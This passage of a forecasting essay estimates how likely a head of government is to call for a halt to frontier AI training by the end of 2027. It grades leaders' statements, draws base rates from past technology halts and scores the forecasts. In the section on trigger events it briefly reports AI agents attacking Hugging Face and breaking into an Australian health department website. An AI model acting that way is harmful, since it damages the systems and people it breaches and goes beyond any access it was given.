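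On Tuesday 22 September António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, used his farewell address to leaders to call for the "responsible pacing" of AI. The phrase would score 2 if a prime minister had used it, but Guterres heads an organisation, not a country, so he is excluded from both counts. Emmanuel Macron and Stubb pressed for stronger controls, while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre. Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister and a signatory, scores another 1 for saying he would keep pressing for guardrails despite Trump's opposition (AAP News' *'Wait and see': PM unfazed by Trump call to let AI rip*).

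Two events on Wednesday 23 September are relevant but don't count as endorsements by a head of government. Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council and asked for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that Bernie Sanders and other legislators introduced a bill in Washington to ban superintelligence permanently and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Sanders is a senator, so his bill would count only if a president adopted it.

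### Paris and Shenzhen

On 9 November France gathered governments and companies in Paris. The meeting's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists six countries whose heads of state or government signed: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft but not Google or Meta.

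The participants list three areas of agreement: a clear and predictable regulatory framework, quick results on transparency, incident reporting and risk management, and rigorous standards for evaluation. A halt is not among them. They also promise to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, and they name loss of control as one of the risks to manage. The declaration scores a 1, like the September appeal. Five of the six countries had already signed that appeal, so France is the only new one.

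A coder would have trouble filling in the names because the published list gives only countries. Finland's signatory could have been President Stubb or Prime Minister Orpo, and only Orpo is a head of government. Bahrain's foreign minister signed in September, but the heading of the Paris list implies someone more senior. This makes no difference at grade 1, but if the same six had called for a halt, the strict count could have been anything from four to six.

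Castillo and Chan reported that Trump and Xi Jinping planned to discuss AI on 24 September. Afterwards the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary, without giving details, while the Chinese account was that AI should stay "always under human control". Both leaders score a 1.

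This went further than Trump's position in September, when he said that no guardrail was necessary beyond himself, but it should not be given much weight. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement after the talks included this.

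China's formal head of government is the premier, Li Qiang, while Xi Jinping is head of state and leads the party. If the list of offices attached to the forecasting question named only the premier, Xi could publicly call for a worldwide halt and the question would still resolve No. The list should name Xi's office for the same reason that the strict count for 1985 includes Mikhail Gorbachev.

In Britain, Andy Burnham said "we need to draw a line in the sand" in his 30 November remarks to MPs, described earlier. This is a 1 because he was asking for guardrails, although the phrase sounds like a 3 out of context.

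### A verifiable global pause

On Sunday 6 December Amodei went further than he had in September. AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reported that he still opposed a pause by the United States alone. But he supported a "truly global, verifiable pause that included China", writing "then yes, we should do it". He thought such a pause was very unlikely to happen, and especially to last, but added "but we should try" (The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026)).

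If a head of government posted the same words, two coders might well disagree on the score. Without the last four words, the post is only an offer to join in if everybody else stops, which scores a 1 because it contains no request. "We should try" makes it a request that governments attempt a pause that would bind the speaker's own country, which scores a 3, marked as conditional. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, described the same post as support for a pause only as part of a verifiable freeze that includes China, omitting the call to try. A journalist's paraphrase could therefore lower a statement's score by two grades.

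Two days later, a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether China would agree to coordinated measures like this to slow AI down. Spokeswoman Mao Ning said China had noted the remarks, according to Yicai's *中方是否支持各国协作讨论暂停AI开发的有关机制？* (2026). She said governments should judge the right level of regulation precisely and "promptly improve measures to prevent it from getting out of control", in The News International's English version. She added that China supported detailed discussions of AI safety at the United Nations and a broadly agreed global framework.

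Mao's reply scores a 1, and a note should record that she did not answer the question about a pause. Her reply sounds friendlier than Guo's in September, which could reasonably give a campaigner some hope, but the two could easily reflect the same policy because the questions were different. Guo was asked about an essay that also proposed limits on chip sales to China, while Mao was asked about a pause that would include China as an equal.

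### The two models withdrawn in June

The United States is a doubtful case. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes both steps.

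A department gave the June order, so it goes in the broad count as a 4, limited to one company's models. Under the coding rules, it moves to the strict count if the president publicly defends it. Trump may have done so in the post where he rejected guardrails, writing that his administration had "stopped AI 'people' from doing bad, or potentially bad, 'things'" and giving Amodei as the example. He was probably referring to the June order, but he didn't name it, and the administration had other disputes with Anthropic.

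The order also stopped people from using two finished models for nineteen days, but it did not stop anyone from training new ones. It is a clear No by the standard of the model question, and a doubtful 4 by the looser standard that counted Naoto Kan's request about one power plant and Edi Rama's closure of TikTok. AI's strict count is therefore 0 or 1, depending on how much of the technology a leader has to stop, just as the count for the ten technologies was 0 or 3. The count of 0 is more useful for forecasting a call to halt training.

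The case is also a reason not to predict leaders' actions from their rhetoric, because the only head of government who may have halted any frontier AI has also been the most vocal in refusing to slow it down.

### Data centres and weapons

Calls to stop building data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI, need a separate count. Singapore's government stopped approving new ones in 2019 and began allowing them again in 2022. In February 2022 the Dutch planning minister, Hugo de Jonge, stopped municipalities from permitting very large ones for nine months. Each decision scores a 4, but the Singaporean one has no named leader and the Dutch one came from a minister rather than a head of government. Both governments acted because they were short of electricity and land, not because of dangerous models, and developers could build elsewhere.

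In December 2025, Sanders asked for a national moratorium on new data centres, partly to slow AI down. If a head of government made the same request because of the danger of AI, the statement would score a 3 for data centres and probably a 2 for AI, because training could continue in existing data centres. Trump has taken the opposite position, complaining in his September post of "a SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres.

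Calls to ban autonomous weapons are also easy to confuse with calls to pause frontier AI. Pope Francis told the G7 leaders in June 2024 that the world should ultimately ban lethal autonomous weapons. He might count as a head of government because the pope governs Vatican City, although the Vatican is not a UN member. But he was asking to end one use of AI, which wouldn't stop a company from training a more powerful model.

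### Calls that the record may have missed

No explicit call by a sitting head of government for a halt to AI training has surfaced in English-language news. This is only weak evidence that nobody made one, because press reports quoted only a few of the dozens of leaders who, according to Aguirre, demanded urgent action during the UN week alone. Euronews' *Leaders push for stronger AI safeguards at UN* (2026) described AI as a major topic of the whole assembly.

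The speeches given there are the best place to start the multilingual search described earlier. Searching for "moratorium" and its equivalents would also return pauses like Kristersson's and the Dutch one, so someone would have to read each result.

Until somebody does that work, we can say only that no head of government is known to have called for pausing AI. Even if none has, a record of this length is compatible with a substantial chance of a first call, as the upper-bound calculation showed.

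### The statements and their grades

| Speaker | Date | Deciding words | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Heads of government and Xi** | | | |
| Biden, United States | April 2023 | "make sure their products are safe" | 1 |
| Sunak, Britain | October 2023 | "humanity could lose control of AI completely" | 1 |
| Kristersson, Sweden | June 2025 | Asked for a pause in the AI Act | 0 (rules, not AI) |
| Trump, United States | September 2026 | "whoever wins AI, wins" | 0 (refused) |
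| Fourteen signatories of the joint appeal | 21 September 2026 | "mandatory pre-deployment testing" | 1 (one joint text) |
| Leaders of six countries, Paris | 9 November 2026 | "rigorous safety standards" | 1 (one joint text; some names unclear) |
| Trump, United States | November 2026 | "joint guardrails" | 1 |
| Xi, China | November 2026 | "always under human control" | 1 (party leader) |
| Burnham, Britain | 30 November 2026 | "draw a line in the sand" | 1 |
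| **Boundary case** | | | |
| US Commerce Department, perhaps defended by Trump | June 2026 | "stopped AI 'people' from doing bad" | 4 (doubtful; two models, no halt to training) |
| **Other officials** | | | |
| Stubb, Tokayev, Rinkēvičs, Sandu | 21 September 2026 | Same joint appeal | 1 (separate prime minister) |
| Three foreign ministers and von der Leyen | 21 September 2026 | Same joint appeal | 1 |
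| Guterres, United Nations | 22 September 2026 | "responsible pacing" | 2 (outside both counts) |
| Mao Ning, Chinese foreign ministry | 8 December 2026 | "prevent it from getting out of control" | 1 (didn't answer on a pause) |
| **Company head, for comparison** | | | |
| Amodei, Anthropic | 12 September 2026 | "We must slow the pace" | 2 |
| Amodei, Anthropic | 6 December 2026 | "then yes, we should do it" | 3 (conditional) |
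| **Data centres, counted separately** | | | |
| Singapore's government | 2019 | Stopped approving new data centres | 4 (no named leader) |
| De Jonge, Netherlands | February 2022 | Nine-month halt to very large ones | 4 (minister) |

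## Turning the historical rate into a forecast for AI

No head of government is known to have called for a halt to training frontier AI. The forecasts below give the chance of a first call by the end of 2027 from any head of government, from the leader of a G7 country, and from the leader of the United States or China.

A call counts if it would satisfy the model question above, with Xi Jinping's office on the list. A call to ban particular uses, such as the one in Euronews' *Macron wants AI banned wherever it threatens children* (2026), wouldn't count. The calculations treat the time from mid-December 2026 to the end of 2027 as one year, which makes the results very slightly too low.

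### Starting rates

The starting rates have to measure the same thing, so each of them becomes the chance of at least one call in a year.

| Source of the rate | Any head of government | G7 leader | US or Chinese leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's own record since March 2023 | 13% | 6.5% | 2.7% |
| Average technology that leaders have halted | 8% | 4.3% | 1.7% |
| Scientists' appeals | 7% | 7% | not used |
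| Nuclear-armed states halting tests | not used | not used | 3.9% |
| **Average of the log-odds** | **9%** | **5.8%** | **2.6%** |

The first two figures for any head of government come from the previous calculations. For appeals, adding the 2023 AI letter to the nine appeals by biologists gives one success in ten. The Jeffreys estimate is then 14 per cent within two years, or about 7 per cent for a single year. The G7 figure for appeals is the same because the one leader who responded, Helmut Kohl, led a G7 country.

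The other G7 figures assume half as many calls as the worldwide figures, because leaders of today's G7 countries made 25 of the 50 strict calls. American and Chinese leaders made ten, so their share is a fifth. It would be a mistake to calculate the G7's rate from its own leaders' silence on AI, because the number of leaders cancels out, as it did for the whole world, and the result for seven silent leaders would be the same 13 per cent as for all 193.

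For the United States and China, the forecast uses the rate for nuclear testing instead of the rate for the appeals, because nuclear testing is the closest precedent for two rivals. An estimated 75 per cent of nuclear-armed states halt tests at some point in 70 years. This implies a chance of about 2 per cent per year for each state, or 3.9 per cent per year that at least one of two states halts.

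The odds of an event are p / (1 − p), where p is its probability, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The three rates for any head of government have log-odds of −1.90, −2.44 and −2.59. Their average is −2.31, which gives odds of 0.099 and a probability of 9 per cent. An ordinary average of the rates also gives 9 per cent. The two methods differ more when one rate is far from the others, because the ordinary average is then too close to the largest rate.

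### How the adjustments work

A likelihood ratio measures how much more common a feature is among cases with a call than among cases without one. If 40 per cent of cases with a call had the feature and 20 per cent of cases without one did, the ratio is 2, and seeing the feature doubles the odds of a call.

Multiplying several ratios assumes that the features are independent, but here they aren't, because the same incidents that alarmed voters also led executives to ask for a slowdown. The ratios below are therefore closer to 1 than they would be if each feature were considered alone.

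Some of them come from comparing the 22 controversies described earlier. In 12 of these, a head of government called for a halt: nuclear bomb tests in the 1950s, 1980s and 1990s, biological weapons, nuclear fuel reprocessing, reactors after Three Mile Island and after Fukushima, cloning, genetically modified crops, fracking, seabed mining, and pathogen research in 2025. In the other ten, no head of government is known to have done so: recombinant DNA (leaving out Gerald Ford's doubtful case), reactors after Chernobyl, pathogen research from 2011 to 2014, gene-edited babies, mirror life, synthetic biology, nanotechnology, in vitro fertilisation, 5G and geoengineering. The cases were chosen by hand, and another researcher could easily choose differently.

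### Have the incidents of 2026 made a call more likely?

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for an event that suddenly puts a problem on the agenda. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland described these events as sudden, fairly rare and harmful, and wrote that the public and policymakers learn about them at almost the same time. He compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and argued that their effect depends heavily on whether organised groups are ready to use them. John Kingdon had argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that policy changes when attention to a problem coincides with an available solution and a favourable political mood.

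The historical cases give two very different ratios for the effect of a recent trigger event, meaning an accident, scandal or discovery. One ratio comes from the 22 controversies. A trigger came shortly before the first call in four of the 12 with a call (33 per cent), and a similar event occurred in five of the ten without one (50 per cent). Dividing the first share by the second gives 0.7, so a trigger appears to make a call slightly less likely. But all 22 technologies had already frightened people, often because of a trigger, so this comparison probably understates how much a trigger raises the chance of a call.

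Following one technology over time gives a much higher ratio. Nuclear power has existed for about 70 years, and leaders' calls to halt it came in four waves: Sweden's in 1980, Spain's in 1984, the one after Fukushima and South Korea's in 2017. Two of the four waves (50 per cent) began within about a year of a famous accident. Only one of the other 66 or so years (1.5 per cent), the one after Chernobyl, followed such an accident. The ratio of the two percentages is 33.

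A ratio of 2 seems more suitable for AI than the logarithmic midpoint of 0.7 and 33, which is about 5, because nothing so far resembles a reactor meltdown. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents comes closest to Birkland's description. An OpenAI agent also got into an Australian health department website, but that incident fits less well because the government heard about it months later. Anthony Albanese complained that the company had taken too long to reveal it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

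Leaders also responded with the solutions they already had. After the breach, the Australian government planned a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The 22 signatories of the September appeal asked for testing. In Kingdon's terms, officials have designs for regulators and tests but no agreed design for a pause. After Fukushima, safety reviews were the solution already available. More incidents in 2027 are very likely, but another like those of 2026 would probably lead to more regulation rather than a pause.

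### Industry and rivalry

Seabed mining gives a rough measure of how much a country's stake in an industry matters. Of the 46 countries that support a pause, three (6.5 per cent) sponsor a company or institute with an exploration contract, compared with 13 of the 126 or so other members of the seabed authority (10 per cent), a ratio of 0.6. An exploration contract is a small stake compared with the American AI industry, so 0.5 may be too high for the United States and China. In September 2026 Donald Trump defended AI and data centres with the words "Don't kill the Golden Goose!" (Edelson, 2026, *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions*).

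The ratio is 0.8 for the G7, because its members' stakes vary. Emmanuel Macron, for example, is the G7 leader most willing to ask for halts to other technologies, but France has its own frontier developer, Mistral. Three and a half weeks after hosting the Paris meeting on AI safety, he called for faster investment so that Europe could keep up with the United States and China (Euronews, *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment*, 2026). The ratio is 1 for the world as a whole, because most countries have no frontier laboratory to protect.

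Rivalry should matter mostly to the United States and China. Seven nuclear-armed states have halted tests, but only the Soviet Union and France took a real risk by doing so while a rival carried on. A state that kept testing nearly always had a rival doing the same. That suggests a ratio of around 0.3. The forecast uses 0.5, partly because the starting rate from nuclear tests already includes some of the effect of rivalry, and partly because a leader can ask everyone to stop without stopping first. The ratio for the G7 is again 0.8.

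An expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought getting companies and countries to slow down could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. This is a good reason to doubt that a pause will happen, but a weaker reason to doubt that a head of government will call for one, since Nehru called for a halt to nuclear tests nine years before the first test ban treaty.

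### Worried voters and coming elections

Americans are worried about AI. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, published on 8 October 2026, reports that 64 per cent of those polled said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, while 8 per cent said too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) reports that 73 per cent of respondents to a September Quinnipiac poll were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

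Neither question was about a pause. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may want a halt, slower progress, or just better customer service. Most of the older controversies also have no comparable polls, so nobody can calculate a proper ratio. Bernardi and colleagues suggested that public agreement matters when there are also organised opponents and political allies. AI has some of both, including Bernie Sanders and the other sponsors of the superintelligence bill that Barrett reported on. The forecasts use a ratio of 1.2, which is mostly a guess.

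At least five of the 50 strict calls (10 per cent), those by Merkel, Berlusconi, Fälldin, Johnson and Ford, came in the three months before a national election, a major state election or a referendum on the technology. A government that faces a national election every four years spends about 6 per cent of its time in the three months before one, so calls were at most 1.6 times as common in pre-vote periods as they would be if spread evenly over time. The true ratio is lower because the 6 per cent leaves out state elections and referendums.

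Elections happen somewhere every year, so they don't change the global forecast. In the G7, France elects a president in April 2027, and Macron can't stand again. The ratio there is 1.1 because candidates may make promises and one of them will take office in May. The United States has no national election in 2027. Edelson described AI as a burning issue in the 2026 midterm campaign, but the campaign didn't lead Trump to call for a halt.

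### When the developers ask

Unusually, the people building AI have asked governments to help slow it down. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed that companies share new models with an American standards body 30 days before launch, and that the laboratories could coordinate a slowdown if major risks emerged. Semafor described this as calling for oversight and, potentially, "a mandated pause". The same month, employees of several AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development. They didn't ask any company to slow down yet, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause". Dario Amodei went further than either proposal in December, when he supported a global pause that governments could verify.

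The older cases suggest, surprisingly, that a leader is less likely to call for a halt when the people doing the work ask for one or support it. They did so in four of the ten controversies without a leader's call (recombinant DNA, bird flu research, gene-edited babies and mirror life), but in only one of the 12 with a call, when the biotechnology industry backed Bill Clinton on cloning. The rate in controversies with a call was therefore about 0.2 times the rate in those without.

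The likely reason is that scientists who could stop by themselves didn't need a president's help. AI companies say they can't stop alone because their rivals would race ahead, so they are asking governments to step in. Their requests also make it harder to accuse a prime minister who endorses a pause of not understanding the technology. These reasons justify a ratio above 1, and the forecasts use 1.5. This adjustment contradicts the historical comparison more strongly than any other, so a sceptical reader might question it first.

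### Forecasters have been too slow

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The largest errors came from the general public and from superforecasters, who have excellent records on other subjects. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the figure was already $100 billion in July. Todd had also been too cautious. He predicted that models would score 32 per cent on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of the year, and they reached 94 per cent by September.

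These errors concern technology and money, and politicians may be as slow to react as ever. But faster progress gives leaders more to react to each year. A ratio of 1.2 allows for this effect, some of which forecasts anchored to older technologies are likely to miss.

### Three forecasts

| Feature | Any head of government | G7 leader | US or Chinese leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent trigger event | 2 | 2 | 2 |
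| Stake of domestic industry | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Rivalry | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Public opinion | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Approaching election | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Developers' requests | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Forecasters' recent errors | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| **All ratios multiplied** | **4.3** | **3.0** | **1.1** |
| Starting odds | 0.099 | 0.062 | 0.027 |
| Adjusted odds | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.029 |
| **Forecast to the end of 2027** | **30%** | **16%** | **3%** |

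For the forecast about any head of government, the last step is 0.43 / (1 + 0.43) = 0.30. The three forecasts overlap because a call for a pause by the American president would make all of them come true.

The next table shows what happens if a forecaster changes one choice and keeps the rest.

| Choice | Any head of government | G7 leader | US or Chinese leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 30% | 16% | 3% |
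| No adjustments | 9% | 6% | 3% |
| Start only from AI's record, uniform prior | 58% | 31% | 6% |
| Start only from AI's record, prior of a tenth of a call | 12% | 4% | under 1% |
| Add reactor accidents as a fourth starting rate, drop the trigger ratio | 30% | 14% | 3% |
| Trigger ratio of 5 | 52% | 32% | 7% |
| Historical ratios for triggers (0.7) and developers (0.2) | 2% | 1% | under 1% |

The forecast for any head of government ranges widely, from 2 to 58 per cent. Most of that range comes from the prior and the two ratios for triggers and developers. The forecast for the United States and China never exceeds 7 per cent, so it varies least in percentage points, although its odds vary just as much.

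The fourth starting rate in the table is the 63 per cent chance that a head of government somewhere will call for a pause after a famous reactor accident. The rate is 38 per cent in the other two columns, because one accident in three led to a call by a G7 leader and one in three to a call by Wen Jiabao. These rates are already conditional on a trigger, so applying the trigger ratio as well would count the trigger's effect twice.

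### Too general and too fast

One objection to applying the historical rate to AI is that AI is harder to replace than the older technologies. A country can replace a nuclear reactor with a gas plant, but a frontier model can write software, design drugs or run a call centre, so a halt would affect nearly every industry and leaders have more to fear from it. In *Should we put the brakes on AI?* (Tribe, 2026), the computer scientist Andrew Lensen pointed out that the treaty protecting the ozone layer succeeded when there was a clear alternative and acting cost much less. He thought AI looked more like climate change, where governments missed their target of limiting warming to 1.5 degrees.

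The speed of events in AI could make leaders either more or less likely to call for a pause. The controversy over seabed mining developed over years before four leaders spoke in 2022, whereas in AI an appeal by 22 signatories came within months of an attack by a swarm of agents. One year of events in AI may give leaders as many occasions for a call as several years of an older controversy, in which case the yearly starting rates would be too low. But leaders may be less willing to propose a halt if it could be out of date before their officials agree on its wording.

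AI is also harder to monitor than nuclear testing. Seismometers in other countries can detect an underground explosion, but from outside a data centre, a training run looks much like any other use. Governments controlled the bomb tests and could stop them with an order, whereas private companies develop AI.

These are good arguments, and some may well be stronger than the ratios in the table, but none of them contains a probability. A forecaster who thinks AI is too general for leaders to halt still needs a starting probability and has to decide how far the argument lowers it, such as from 9 per cent to 6 or from 50 per cent to 40. The forecaster can then add the argument to the table as another ratio. For example, if AI's usefulness halves the odds, 30 per cent falls to 18, and if its speed doubles them, 30 per cent rises to 46.

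The objection that AI is unlike earlier technologies is strongest against treating the starting rate as precise. If AI really is unlike anything before it, the older cases deserve less weight, and the forecast should depend more on what the forecaster believes about AI itself. This doesn't necessarily make a head of government less likely to call for a pause.

### Comparison with forecasting markets

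None of the large forecasting sites seems to have a live question on whether a head of government will call for an AI pause, so there is no forecast to compare directly with these numbers. The earlier questions on Metaculus and Manifold were about companies, and their forecasts of 2.5 and 25 per cent differed partly because the questions were worded differently. If a site opens a question on leaders that also counts calls to prohibit superintelligence, its forecast should be higher than 30 per cent.

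### What a call would foretell

Of the 50 strict calls, 28 were orders for a halt at home and 22 were requests. The orders took effect almost by definition, but the requests did so much less often. Eight of the requests came from leaders who signed the Denver text on cloning, and seven of their countries now have a law against it. Of the other 14, only Naoto Kan's request to close one nuclear plant led to the halt the leader wanted within two years. Requests from Nehru, five leaders in 1986, George W. Bush and others failed. Nobody is mining the deep seabed commercially, but that is mostly because the rules aren't finished.

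The first call for an AI pause would probably be a request from a leader whose country has no frontier laboratory, since few countries have one. One success in 14 gives a Jeffreys estimate of 10 per cent for the chance that such a request leads to a halt. The chance that a head of government calls for a pause by the end of 2027 and that this leads to a halt is then about 0.30 × 0.10, or 3 per cent. The 10 per cent estimate would not apply to an American or Chinese order to halt training, which would stop work at once.

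At least ten of the 28 halts that leaders ordered ended within about five years, and some of the others are too recent to judge. Halts by rival countries were shorter, with five of the 11 pauses in nuclear testing ending within four years. Even a short pause could matter more for AI than for reactors. Amodei argued that an extra year or two would be very useful. But a country that broke the pause first could gain a great deal in a few months.

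### What should move the forecast

A deadly AI accident that the public and governments heard about on the same day would most raise the chance of a head of government endorsing a pause. The best starting point for forecasting any leader's response would then be the 63 per cent rate from reactor accidents. More incidents like those of 2026 shouldn't change the forecast much, because the trigger ratio already accounts for them.

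A head of government who called for slower AI development would be the first known to reach grade 2 on AI. Such a call should roughly double the odds in the first forecast, raising the probability from 30 to 46 per cent, though the factor of two is a guess. The forecast could also fall. If several AI companies voluntarily stopped development together, the pattern of 1974 would become a much better guide, and replacing the developers' ratio of 1.5 with 0.2 would lower the probability from 30 to 5 per cent.

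Changes to joint texts also matter for the forecast. The September appeal and the Paris declaration are still open to new signatures, according to the President of the Republic of Finland and the Prime Minister of Canada. More signatures on the current texts would add little, but a new version in which a dangerous capability triggered a stop, and not just a meeting, could produce twenty calls for a pause at once. The companies that signed in Paris promised shutdown mechanisms, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, although the French safety group CeSIA thought the text was too weak. Being able to switch off a model is different from promising not to train the next one, but a leader who supports the first could call for the second in a single speech.

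For the third forecast, the most useful sign would be technical talks between the United States and China on checking each other's training runs. If those talks justified removing the downward adjustment for rivalry, the probability would rise from 3 to about 5 per cent. Another friendly but vague summit statement shouldn't change the forecast.

The forecast should also fall as the year passes without a call for a halt. A 30 per cent chance over a year corresponds to 0.36 expected calls. If no head of government has called for a halt by 1 October 2027, a quarter of the year remains and the chance falls to about 9 per cent. It should fall a little further because most leaders will already have given their speeches at the UN General Assembly.

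### Scoring the forecasts

At the end of 2027, readers can compare these forecasts with simpler ones using the Brier score, which is the average squared error. The table shows the score averaged over all three questions, and lower is better.

| What happens by the end of 2027 | These forecasts (30, 16, 3) | No adjustments (9, 6, 3) | "Never" (0, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No call | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0 |
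| A leader outside the G7 and China calls | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| A G7 leader other than the US president calls | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| The US president calls | 0.71 | 0.88 | 1 |

The adjusted forecasts score better than the others if anybody calls for a halt and worse if nobody does. On the first question, a forecast of 30 per cent has a better expected score than one of 9 per cent if the true chance is above 19.5 per cent, the midpoint between them. One year's result isn't enough to tell whether it is. The three questions also overlap too much to count as separate tests, so a fairer test would be to repeat them every year and include similar questions about other technologies, such as mirror life and geoengineering.
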